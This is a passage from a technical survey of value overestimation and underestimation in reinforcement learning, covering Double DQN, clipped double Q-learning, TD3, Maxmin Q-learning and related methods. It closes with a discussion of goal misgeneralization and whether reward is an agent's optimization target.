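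In the scores below, 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player. The human starts are 100 positions per game taken from an expert's play. They test whether the agent can do more than repeat a memorized sequence.

| Scores over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Tuned Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 5 minutes of play | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Mean, 5 minutes of play | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
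| Median, up to 30 minutes from human starts | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Mean, up to 30 minutes from human starts | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

In the 5-minute test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and neither scored in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Switching from DQN to Double DQN raised the score from 233 to 617 per cent in *Road Runner* but lowered it from 63 to 21 per cent in *Centipede*. In *Pong*, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. Overestimation evidently hurts some policies much more than others.

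The tuned version copies the network a third as often. Right after each copy the two networks are identical, so selecting an action with one and valuing it with the other is the same as taking the ordinary maximum. Longer intervals give them more time to diverge. The tuned version also explores less and slightly changes the network's last layer, so its higher scores can't be attributed to the longer interval alone.

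### When the two estimates share errors

The lemma requires independent estimates, and an older copy of a network has many of the same errors as the network itself. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the error in the first reading also appears, on average, in the second. In the reward-free world, the selected action's second reading is then $0.6\rho$ too high, and the estimates settle at

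$$\frac{\gamma \times 0.6\,\rho}{1-\gamma} = 5.4\,\rho$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ the steady value is 2.7. When the discount factor is high, even a small $\rho$ gives a large steady value. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\rho = 0.1$ gives 5.9, which is more than Q-learning's bias at a discount factor of 0.9.

Errors shared between selecting and evaluating an action raise the value estimate, while selecting the wrong action lowers it. Zhu and Rigotti prove that an estimator with partly shared errors lies on average between the double estimator and the ordinary maximum, and that some degree of sharing cancels the bias exactly. Their *self-correcting Q-learning* applies this result with a single table. To select the next action, it subtracts from each estimate $\beta$ times that estimate's latest change, so an action whose estimate has just risen sharply is less likely to be selected. It then takes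 the selected action's value from the unadjusted table.

The neural version replaces the latest change with the difference between the target network and the current network. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives DQN, setting it to 1 gives Double DQN, and larger values extend the correction beyond Double DQN's. The $\beta$ that removes the bias is unknown in practice, but Zhu and Rigotti suggest values from 2 to 4, or higher if rewards are very noisy.

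### Training two estimates on each other

Another approach is to make the two estimates more independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) returns to van Hasselt's original design and trains two sets of action values, each of which uses the other to value the action it selects. Each set has its own target network and trains on a different random batch from the replay buffer. In the main version, the two sets are separate outputs of one network and share all its hidden layers.

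Nagarajan and colleagues compared Deep Double Q-learning with the tuned Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. Deep Double Q-learning did better in 47 games, and its average score over the middle half of all runs was 31 per cent higher. Double DQN overestimated its returns in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Deep Double Q-learning also overestimated, but by less in 42 of the 57 games.

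Two variants share fewer weights, so their estimates are less closely linked.

| Version | What the two sets of estimates share | Score compared with Double DQN | Estimates compared with real returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outputs | All hidden layers | 31% higher | Usually too high |
| Separate final layers | Only the layers that process the image | 32% higher | Lower, often too low |
| Separate networks | No weights | 23% higher | Lowest, often too low |

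Less sharing steadily reduced the estimates, as the argument about shared errors predicts, but it did not steadily improve the scores. Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each set its own replay buffer, which reduced overestimation further. Scores fell slightly for the version with shared layers and substantially for the version with separate networks. The researchers suggest that shared layers help the network learn useful features and that training on separate data requires each network to generalize more.

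Deep Double Q-learning also updates its weights half as often as Double DQN, which could by itself slow the build-up of errors. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled its update rate to match on 11 games, it still overestimated less than Double DQN, though it scored lower than at its original rate. Giving Double DQN the lower update rate did not improve its scores. The lower rate alone therefore does not explain the gain.

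### A poor value that persists

Underestimation can also prevent an agent from finding a better reward. Ren and colleagues show this with two states, a discount factor of 0.99 and errors uniform between −1 and 1. In the second state, every action gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state, so the state is worth 100. In the first state, staying gives 1.1 per step, while leaving gives 1 and leads to the second state. The best policy is to stay, which is worth 110, compared with 100 for leaving.

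The double estimator has three approximate fixed points in this problem:

| Value of the first state | How often the agent selects staying |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

At the lowest one, the estimate for staying is $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.162$, or about 100.26. Leaving is worth only 0.26 less, so errors of up to 1 make the agent choose leaving 38 per cent of the time. These wrong choices hold the state's value near 100, which keeps the gap small. At 110, staying looks better by 10, so the errors never change the choice.

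The middle point is a threshold. If the value starts slightly below it, updates on average lower it to 100.162, and if it starts slightly above, they raise it to 110. Random errors can push the value above the threshold, but this can take a long time. Ren and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs that started at 100, with normally distributed errors and small steps. After 200,000 updates, nearly a third had not found the best solution.

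None of these values exceeds 110, so none contains phantom value. Ordinary Q-learning does worse in the same example. Taking the maximum adds a third of a point per step in the second state, which raises that state's value from 100 to 133. The first state's value settles at about 133.5, of which about 23 is phantom value, and the agent chooses to leave about 40 per cent of the time. Q-learning has no other fixed point here. Adding the same random errors to two sets of values and taking the maximum cannot widen the gap between them, so the contraction argument for discounted tables still applies. The double estimator does have a better fixed point, at 110, but may take very long to reach it.

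As a remedy, Ren and colleagues propose a lower bound on the target. They group similar stored states into a small table, compute its values from the recorded transitions, and use the larger of the table's value and the double estimator's. In the two-state example, a lower bound of 100.5 was enough to get the agent out of the poor region. On Atari games, the method reached higher final scores than Double DQN and learned faster. A bound that is too high would bring back overestimation, so they include only recorded actions in the table.

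### Sources that a second estimate does not remove

Evaluating an action with a second set of value estimates helps when that set's errors are independent of the errors in the set used to select the action. Several sources of phantom value add the same excess to both sets, so the second set doesn't remove it.

High starting values are the simplest case. If both tables start at 10 in a reward-free loop without discounting, each table's target is the other's 10, so neither changes. With a discount factor below 1 the values shrink, but each table gets only half the updates. At a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, halving the values takes about 1,390 steps, compared with 693 for a single table.

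Shared weights cause a similar problem. The two-state example with weight $w$ had only one action, so the choice of action did not contribute to the growth. With two weights that train on each other, each moves towards 1.98 times the other. If both start at 0.01, they still grow without limit, at about half the speed of $w$ per step.

Entries that training never updates also keep their values. In the row of four states without rewards, if both tables hold 10 for the last state, the first state's estimate stays at 7.29 in both. The convergence proof does not cover this case because it requires infinitely many updates of every entry.

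With fixed data, a second network can remove part of the error. Suppose two networks learn from the same hospital records and must estimate the value of a drug that no doctor gave. If their errors for that drug are independent and average zero, choosing a drug with one network and valuing it with the other removes the bias from the selection. But because the networks learn from the same patients, they may extrapolate in the same direction. If both value the drug at 50 when it is worth 5, the target uses 50 whichever network chooses the drug.

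## Clipped targets

A double estimator uses the second critic's value for the selected action, even when the first critic's value is lower. *Clipped double Q-learning* uses the lower of the two values. Reinforcement learning papers also use "clipping" for three other operations, which affect phantom value in different ways.

### Four operations called clipping

| Operation | What it does | Effect on phantom value |
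|---|---|---|
| Clipped double target | Uses the smaller of two critics' estimates for the next action | Lowers it wherever the critics disagree |
| Range limit | Keeps the target within the returns that are possible | Removes only the part above the limit |
| Reward clipping | Replaces every reward beyond, say, −1 or 1 with the nearer limit | Changes what the values should predict |
| Error clipping | Limits how far a single update can move an estimate | Slows its growth |

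The 2015 DQN agent used both reward clipping and error clipping. Reward clipping changes the task. A gamble that wins 1 or loses 5 with equal probability loses 2 on average, but its clipped rewards, 1 and -1, average 0, so an agent with perfectly accurate values for the clipped task would value the gamble at 0. Clipped rewards are also less noisy, which reduces the maximization bias. In roulette, a 35-dollar win on a bet's first trial would raise its estimate to 1 instead of 35. Reward clipping can't remove phantom value that comes from initial estimates or from a network's errors, because that value can arise without any reward.

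Error clipping limits the temporal-difference error, usually to between −1 and 1. In the two-state example, where both estimates share the weight $w$, this takes effect after about 50 updates. From then on, $w$ grows by 0.1 per update instead of by 9.8 per cent. It still grows without limit, but it takes about 10 million updates, instead of 198, to reach a million. In the reward-free world with four actions, the estimate still settles at about 5.4, because the average error there is zero and leaves almost nothing to clip.

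### Overestimation without a maximum

DDPG's target uses the critic's estimate for the action the actor chooses, without taking a maximum over actions. Fujimoto and colleagues showed in 2018 that actor-critic methods like this still overestimate values, because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates.

Suppose every action in some state is worth 0. The critic's estimate is correct for the actor's current action, but its estimates slope upwards to one side, with either side equally likely. The error for any given action then averages zero. The actor moves in whichever direction the estimates increase, so its new action always has a positive estimate.

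The proof compares two small updates of the same actor. One follows the critic's estimates $Q_\theta$ and produces the policy $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the true values $Q^\pi$, which the agent does not know, and produces $\pi_{\text{true}}$. On average over states,

$$Q_\theta(\pi_{\text{approx}}) \;\ge\; Q_\theta(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{approx}})$$

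The outer two inequalities hold because a small step along a function's gradient raises the function at least as much as any other step of the same length. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not undervalue $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. Together they imply that the critic overvalues the actor it has just trained.

An experiment on a hopping robot supports this account. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics with and without slowly changing target networks. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged to similar levels in both cases, but when the actor kept training on the current critic, they diverged if the target networks changed quickly.

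### The smaller of two critics

The actor-critic version of Double DQN uses the current actor to choose the next action and the older copy of the critic to estimate its value. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this method overestimated values about as much as DDPG. The actor changes slowly, so the current and older networks were too similar to provide independent estimates.

Van Hasselt's original design, with two actors and two critics, worked better but still overestimated. The two critics learn from the same replay buffer and appear in each other's targets, so they share errors. In some states the second critic rates the first actor's action even higher than the first critic does, and the double estimator then makes the overestimate worse. Clipped double Q-learning prevents this by taking the minimum:

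$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}\big(s',\, \pi_\phi(s')\big)$$

Here $\theta'_1$ and $\theta'_2$ are the weights of the two critics' target networks and $\pi_\phi$ is the actor. In practice, a single actor trains on the first critic's estimates, and both critics move towards the same target $y$. This is the ordinary target when the second critic's estimate is higher and the double estimator's target when it is lower, so $y$ never exceeds the target that the first critic alone would give.

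The full algorithm, *TD3*, also changes DDPG by updating the actor only once for every two critic updates and adding a little random noise to the next action in the target, so that narrow peaks in the estimates have less influence. On the hopping robot and a two-legged walking robot, the clipped target greatly reduced DDPG's overestimation.

To see which change mattered, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced TD3's clipped target with other targets and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The table shows average returns at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps each.

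| Target | Running robot | Hopping robot | Walking robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning with two actors | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing the minimum cut the return by about 80 per cent on the four-legged robot and by more than 40 per cent on the hopping and walking robots. It raised the return slightly on the running robot, where Double DQN's target, which barely reduces the bias, did best. Fujimoto and colleagues also added the minimum alone to their tuned DDPG, which raised the four-legged robot's return from 564 to 3,819 but lowered the running robot's from 8,401 to 6,470.

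The method also provably converges to $Q^*$ in a table, under much the same conditions as Double Q-learning. Because both tables move towards the same target, each update shrinks the gap between them. Once they agree, taking the minimum changes nothing and the method is ordinary Q-learning. In roulette, a lucky win would raise both tables together, and the minimum would give no lasting protection. Updating only one randomly chosen table at a time keeps the payouts from reaching both tables at once, and the proof extends to that version.

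### A low value without a penalty

In the reward-free world with four actions, suppose the chosen action is the one with the highest estimate from the first critic, and the target uses the smaller of the two critics' estimates for that action.

Let $x$ be the first critic's error for the action it picked. The second critic's error is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of $x$, so the smaller of the two averages

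$$\int_{-1}^{x} \frac{y}{2}\,dy + x\cdot\frac{1-x}{2} = -\frac{(1-x)^2}{4}$$

This is never above zero. Since $x$ is the largest of four errors, averaging over it gives $-1/15$, or about −0.067. The estimates settle at

$$\frac{0.9 \times (-0.067)}{0.1} = -0.6$$

The plain maximum gave 5.4, so taking the minimum removes all the phantom value and underestimates by 0.6, a ninth as much. With $n$ tied actions the bias per step is $-2/((n+1)(n+2))$, which shrinks quickly toward zero as $n$ grows.

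| Number of actions | Steady value with one critic and a maximum | Steady value with the smaller of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | −0.14 |

With one action there is no overestimation to correct, but taking the minimum of the two estimates still lowers the target by a third of a point at every step. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the accumulated bias is −6.6 points.

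These values are phantom value with the sign reversed, because no penalty justifies them. An agent that could either enter this world without penalty or end the episode with a penalty of 0.3 would learn a value of −0.6 for entering and −0.3 for ending. It would therefore end the episode and take a penalty it could have avoided.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge the underestimation but consider it far preferable to overestimation. The actor avoids an underrated action, so the low estimate stays out of the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the usual argument that a low estimate may slow improvement, whereas a high one can draw the actor towards value that does not exist. This argument works when the error affects one action among several. In the reward-free world, every action's estimate has the same downward shift, so the actor has to pick an underrated action and the shift spreads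 to earlier states.

Avoiding an action also keeps its low estimate from being corrected, because the agent learns nothing about actions it doesn't take. The problem is worse for unfamiliar actions, because the critics' errors vary more there and the minimum falls further below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues present the resulting preference for well-known states as a safety benefit. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) calls the drawback "pessimistic underexploration" and adds a second actor to counter it.

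Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out when the minimum goes too far. Suppose both critics overestimate by $\varepsilon$ on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. The smaller estimate is then wrong by

$$\varepsilon - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

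on average. With independent errors, this is negative if $\sigma$ is more than about 1.8 times $\varepsilon$. With a correlation of 0.9, $\sigma$ has to be more than 5.6 times $\varepsilon$. Critics that agree in their errors therefore give little underestimation, but they also correct little overestimation.

Saglam and colleagues then compared TD3's value estimates with average returns over 1,000 episodes during training on several simulated tasks. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later. The gap between estimates and returns kept growing on the four-legged robot but levelled off on other tasks, including a humanoid. They add a third critic and use $\min(\max(Q_1, Q_2), Q_3)$. If the three critics' errors for a fixed action are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the average error is −0.17, half the −0.33 from taking the minimum of two critics. They report better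 results than TD3 on 12 tasks.

### Choosing the action after taking the minimum

The order of the operations also affects the bias. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, which Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, introduced for agents with a list of discrete actions, the agent keeps $N$ sets of estimates. It first takes the smallest estimate for each action across the sets, then picks the action with the largest of these:

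$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i=1,\ldots,N} Q^i(s',a')$$

In the reward-free world with two critics, the smaller of the two readings for each action averages −0.33. The largest of these smaller readings across the four actions averages 0.19, so the estimates settle at about 1.7 with a discount factor of 0.9. The table compares this with other rules for the same four actions and discount factor.

| Value used for the next state | Bias per step before discounting | Steady value |
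|---|---|---|
| Largest estimate of one critic | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| Mean of two critics for each action, then the largest | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Largest estimate of each critic, then the smaller | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Smaller of two critics for each action, then the largest | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| First critic picks, second values | 0 | 0 |
| First critic picks, the smaller of the two values | −0.07 | −0.6 |

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, describe the difference between the third and fourth rules in terms of a game between a player who raises the value and an adversary who lowers it. Whoever moves second has the advantage, so the value tends to be too low if the adversary chooses the critic after seeing the action, and too high if the player chooses the action after seeing the critic.

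Adding critics lowers the bias of Maxmin Q-learning further. Lan and colleagues prove that for $M$ tied actions with independent errors between $-e$ and $e$, the bias before discounting is

$$e\left[1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k+1/N}\right]$$

With four actions, three critics bring the steady value to about −0.6 and eight bring it to about −5. With ten actions, two critics leave it at 4.1 and four cancel the bias almost exactly. No single number of critics suits an environment where some states have many near ties and others have few. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, note that Maxmin Q-learning generally needs many critics to remove the overestimation. Their method averages the critics and subtracts an adjustable penalty. In the tabular case the penalty is the same for every action, so it lowers the target without changing which action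 is chosen. In the reward-free world with two critics, a penalty of 0.42 would cancel the bias, but the convergence proof requires the penalty to shrink to zero over time.

Lan and colleagues also tested whether correcting overestimation helps or hurts. The agent starts in a state where moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a second state with eight actions, each of which gives a random reward with the same average. When that average was −0.1, moving right was better, and Double Q-learning learned this fastest. When it was 0.1, moving left was better. Ordinary Q-learning learned this fastest because its overestimates led the agent to the noisy state, while Double Q-learning settled on moving right. Maxmin Q-learning shifted towards the better move in both cases.

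REDQ, a method that uses a network *ensemble* of this kind, trains many critics and takes the minimum over a small random subset in each update. The size of the subset controls the pessimism, and the other critics add variety. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) compared five critics, with two sampled each time, against a plain pair of critics. Both worked fairly well, and the larger ensemble did slightly better on two harder tasks, a running dog and a walking humanoid.

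### Dropping the top of the predicted returns

A *distributional critic* predicts the possible returns and their probabilities, and its value estimate is the mean of that distribution. An agent can correct this estimate more gradually by removing a chosen share of the highest predictions. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) use this method, which comes from an earlier algorithm called TQC. They draw samples of the return from two critics, discard the highest few per cent, and pool the rest as the target.

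Truncation discards high samples whether they are errors or real luck. If both critics have perfectly learned the distribution of the slot machine that pays out once in twenty plays, discarding the top 5 per cent removes exactly the wins and lowers the value from −0.45 to −1, the cost of a play. Taking the minimum of the two critics would leave the value at −0.45, because accurate critics agree. Truncation therefore makes an agent avoid gambles even when its estimates are right, and bootstrapping repeats the truncation at every step.

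Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *D2 Actor Critic*, keep the whole distribution from whichever critic has the lower average. They had found that predicting a distribution does not by itself prevent overestimation.

### Limiting the range

An algorithm can also keep targets within the range of possible returns. *B3C* (2025), a method for training several agents together on fixed data, caps targets at the highest return in the dataset, or at a multiple of it. It uses the highest return rather than the average because the trained policy should do better than the policy that produced the data.

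Many distributional critics assign probabilities to a fixed list of returns between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, so the mean return they predict always stays in that range. Any target outside the range is clipped to the nearest end. The designer must choose both limits in advance.

A range limit reliably stops runaway growth. In the two-state example, suppose the designer knows only that no reward exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, returns then cannot exceed 100. The target reaches this limit after about 90 updates, and the first state's estimate settles at 100. The second state's estimate, which training never compares with a target, settles at 200. A critic with a fixed output range would cap that estimate at 100 too.

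Clipping stops the growth, but it does not lower an estimate that is already within the range. At the same discount factor, it would leave the reward-free world's steady value of 59.4 unchanged.

A tighter limit reduces the largest possible phantom value only in proportion to the limit. If the best recorded episode earned 5, B3C would cap every target at 5, but a dead end could still have a value of 5, the same as the start of that episode. The best recorded return may also be partly due to luck. A tight limit can be too low, since a policy that combines the good parts of several recorded episodes might earn more than any of them. This is one reason to set the limit at a multiple of the best recorded return. If several actions reach the limit, the agent can no longer tell which is best.

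### Large normalized critics

TD3 used small critics without normalization, and taking the minimum of two critics' estimates helped contain runaway growth in those estimates. Large normalized critics rarely have this problem, and recent experiments have given conflicting results on whether the minimum still helps enough to justify the bias it introduces.

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, make the strongest case for dropping the minimum. Their agent, BRO, uses the mean of the critics instead. Its critic has about 5 million weights, roughly seven times the usual size, and layer normalization after every dense layer. On a set of simulated control tasks, putting the minimum back was one of the three most harmful changes they tried, along with shrinking the critic and training it less often.

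The same study shows that normalizing the critic limited the values when the minimum wasn't used. On simulated dogs, which are especially hard to control, the normalized critic's estimates averaged 58 and the agent earned 764. With an ordinary network in the same algorithm, estimates averaged 120,000 and the agent earned 167. Taking the mean of two critics can't explain this difference, since both agents did so, and in the reward-free world it removes less than a third of the bias.

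Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found that the minimum can also hurt ordinary critics. They shrank the actor, in some cases to 1 per cent of its usual number of weights, and left the critics unchanged. Performance and the critics' estimates both fell. A full-size actor trained on data a small one had collected also did worse, so poor data was part of the cause.

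Replacing the minimum with the mean or even the maximum raised the estimates and often restored much of the performance. On one hopping task, a small actor without the minimum did better than a full-size actor with it. The effect was weaker when the agents learned from images. Mastikhina and colleagues measured the drop in value relative to the full-size agent, not to real returns. That drop alone doesn't establish underestimation, because a worse policy should have lower values, but the improvement after removing the minimum is better evidence.

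Other experiments favour the minimum. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, trained simulated humanoids with many parallel simulations, batches of 32,768 transitions and a distributional critic without layer normalization. The minimum generally did better than the mean, though they recommend tuning this choice for each task. Each comparison used three runs. Zhang and colleagues report that clipped double Q-learning was crucial to the stability and performance of their distributional critic, even though the critic already had a fixed range.

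The formula from Saglam and colleagues could reconcile the two sides. If the critics overestimate a lot on average, taking the minimum offsets part of the excess. If normalization has already brought the average error near zero, the minimum still subtracts an amount that depends on how much the critics disagree, so the estimates end up too low. This fits the results of BRO and FastTD3, but the two also differ in their tasks, batch sizes and critics, so normalization may not fully explain why their results differ.

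Several papers from 2026 adjust the degree of pessimism. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers each estimate in proportion to the spread of its predicted returns. A moderate reduction cancels the overestimation, but a large one can reverse the order of two actions if the better action is also the more uncertain one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trains agents against deliberate disturbances, which make the critics disagree more and the minimum of their estimates more pessimistic. The method penalizes large disagreements during training, and its agents were more robust than those of an earlier method without the penalty.

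*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) reports an offline experiment on a simulated puzzle in which stronger fixed pessimism reduced overestimation but eventually lowered the success rate. A rule that adapted the amount of pessimism cut overestimation from 0.380 to 0.165 and raised the success rate from 49.0 to 51.5 per cent, though this gain is small and comes from one task. An adaptive rule needs a signal that tracks the size of the critics' errors. In this experiment, disagreement between the two critics had a rank correlation of 0.94 with error size, but it would not reveal an error that both critics share.

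## What unsupported values do to behaviour, and whether they are goals

An agent acts by comparing its value estimates, so phantom value affects behaviour only when it changes the result of a comparison. A small excess can therefore make the agent lose its whole return, even though a very large one can be harmless.

### Even and uneven errors

Suppose an agent can take action A, which is worth 1, or action B, which is worth 0.8. The table shows what a greedy agent does when its estimates contain errors.

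| Error | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | A | 0 |
| Both 5 too high | 6.0 | 5.8 | A | 0 |
| B 0.3 too high | 1.0 | 1.1 | B | 0.2 |
| A 5 too high, B 5.3 too high | 6.0 | 6.1 | B | 0.2 |

Adding the same amount to both estimates never changes the choice. The agent switches to B only if B's error exceeds A's by more than 0.2, the gap between the true values.

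Overestimating every action in a state by the same amount can still affect the decisions that lead there. Suppose that at an earlier junction one move leads to state X, whose best action is worth 1, and another leads to state Y, whose best action is worth 2. The moves themselves give no reward, so at a discount factor of 0.9 they are worth 0.9 and 1.8. If every estimate in X is 5 too high, the move to X appears to be worth 5.4 and the agent takes it. If every estimate in Y is also 5 too high, the move to Y appears to be worth 6.3 and the agent correctly goes there.

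Even an equal excess in every state can cause a mistake if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the junction also has an exit with a reward of 3, more than either move is worth. Nothing follows the exit, so its estimate has no excess, and the agent turns down the 3 for a move with an estimated value of 6.3. In the roulette test, the estimates for 170 bets, all inflated by almost the same amount, exceed the estimate for walking away for the same reason.

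Van Hasselt and colleagues expect no harm to the policy if all value estimates are too high by the same amount, but they show why errors are rarely uniform. For each of ten equally good actions, they fitted a polynomial to the exact, noise-free values at a sample of states. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value at almost every state, and the errors were larger where the sampled states were further apart. Bootstrapping then spreads these uneven errors, so the agent misjudges which states are better than others, as well as how good each one is.

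With a high discount factor, a very small uneven error can stop an agent from ever collecting a reward. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and finish, or stay where it is for one step without reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 0.99, because the agent can still collect the reward on the next step. If the estimate for staying is 1.01, only 0.02 too high, a greedy agent with fixed estimates stays on every step and never collects the reward.

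### When acting removes the error

An agent that keeps learning escapes this trap quickly. Each time the agent stays, the update moves the estimate towards 0.99 times its current value, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate falls below 1 after ten updates.

Trying an overvalued action corrects its estimate most directly when the reward comes immediately. Suppose one action has an estimate of 5 but always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 and has a correct estimate, and both end the episode. With a step size of 0.1, a greedy agent tries the overvalued action 14 times before its estimate drops below 2. The agent then switches to the better action, leaving the other estimate at about 1.9, of which 0.9 is still phantom value. Greedy experience corrects the ranking of the actions but not the remaining error. If the better action's reward later fell to 1.5, the agent would go back to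 the worse one.

Phantom values take longer to correct when the agent finds no reward only at the end of a path. Consider a one-way corridor of 20 moves that ends the episode without reward. The last move has an estimated value of 10, and the earlier estimates are consistent with it at a discount factor of 0.9, so entering the corridor has an estimated value of 1.35. The agent could instead take a reward of 1 at the entrance. With one-step updates and a step size of 1, each trip corrects the estimate for one move, starting with the last and working back to the entrance. The agent therefore walks the corridor 20 times without reward before it takes the reward of 1.

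In three situations, acting does not remove the error within a useful time. An agent trained on fixed data never tries the overvalued action during training. A value that bootstraps on itself may fade so slowly that training ends first. The learning rule may put the error back at every update.

In the reward-free world with four actions, the error renews itself, and this can keep an agent from ever collecting a real reward. Suppose the estimates have settled at 5.4, as they do at a discount factor of 0.9, and every state then gains an exit that ends the episode with a real reward of 3. With errors of up to 1, the readings for the four moves are always at least 4.4 and the reading for the exit is never above 4, so the agent never leaves, although its best policy would be to leave at once.

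More experience does not help this agent, because one-step learning never compares the value estimate with the total reward that follows. A Monte Carlo target would reveal the error, since the rewards on every long walk sum to zero.

### How an actor acquires a critic's mistakes

DDPG trains its actor by changing the actor's weights $\phi$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\;\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\big]$$

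The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, and the second is the effect of the weights on the action. Overestimating every action by the same amount changes neither factor, so it has no direct effect on the actor.

For example, suppose the action $a$ is a force whose true value is $1 - a^2$, which is highest at 0. The critic's estimate is $1 - a^2 + 0.8a$, which is highest at 0.4. If each update moves the action by a tenth of the estimate's slope, the action goes from 0 to about 0.36 after ten updates and approaches 0.4. The critic's estimate at 0.4 is 1.16, but the true value there is 0.84. Adding 100 to all the critic's estimates would not change any of these steps.

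Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an inaccurate critic can overrate a poor action, the actor moves towards that action, and the critic then uses it to compute its next targets. This is one reason TD3 updates the actor less often than the critic, which gives the critic's error time to shrink before the actor changes.

The actor's error also outlasts the critic's. If the critic's estimate changes to the correct $1 - a^2$, each update shrinks the action by a fifth, so it takes 11 updates to bring it from 0.4 to below 0.04. If training stops before those updates and the designers keep only the actor, the action stays at 0.4. The agent then has a preference that came from phantom value, although it no longer contains any value estimates.

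However, an actor may not end up with the critic's preferences. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. They used PPO, a method in which the critic judges how well the actor's choices turned out. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

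They then examined the critic's output on 950 images. It was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. Next, they made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic valued the wall.

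Reaching the coin ended every training episode, so the actor could not learn what to do beyond the wall. The result still shows that a critic's high values do not reliably predict where the actor will go in a new situation.

### Reward, estimates or policy as the goal

Textbooks usually treat reward as the agent's goal. Murphy defines the goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. On this view, an agent that pursues phantom value still has the goal of earning reward but is wrong about how to earn it.

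*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects this view of trained agents. It describes reward as a signal that changes the agent's network, making the computations that preceded it more likely to recur. If designers reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever in the network recognizes trash and moves it to the bin. The robot may later learn that pressing a certain button triggers the reward, but its training has not strengthened any interest in the button.

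Turner argues that training that selects agents for high reward also selects for everything that goes along with reward, such as reaching a red object when the goal is the only red object. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Proofs that learning converges to the best policy don't show that trained agents will pursue reward, because they assume that the agent tries every action, including ones that would destroy it. A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claims to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, such as PPO.

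Respondents in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), an online discussion of Turner's claim, dispute it even for those methods. One compares two networks that choose between two arms, where only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left. If the experimenters stop training and swap the arms, it keeps choosing left. A recurrent network, which has a memory, receives the history of its rewards and trains on many such swaps. With its weights frozen, it fails a few times after a swap and then changes arms. The training method is the same, but the recurrent network has learned a procedure that pursues reward. Another respondent predicts that more capable agents will pursue future reward more accurately, and suggests that humans do this too, but badly.

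These positions have different implications for phantom value, though neither text discusses it. If Turner is right that reward matters only through the changes it makes, a critic's errors can make such changes too, because the critic's estimates help determine which actions an actor repeats. The two-arm example suggests that the outcome depends on whether the trained system uses reward as an input. A recurrent network that had learned to change its choice after several failures would probably abandon an overvalued state soon after finding no reward there, while a network that had learned only a fixed response would not.

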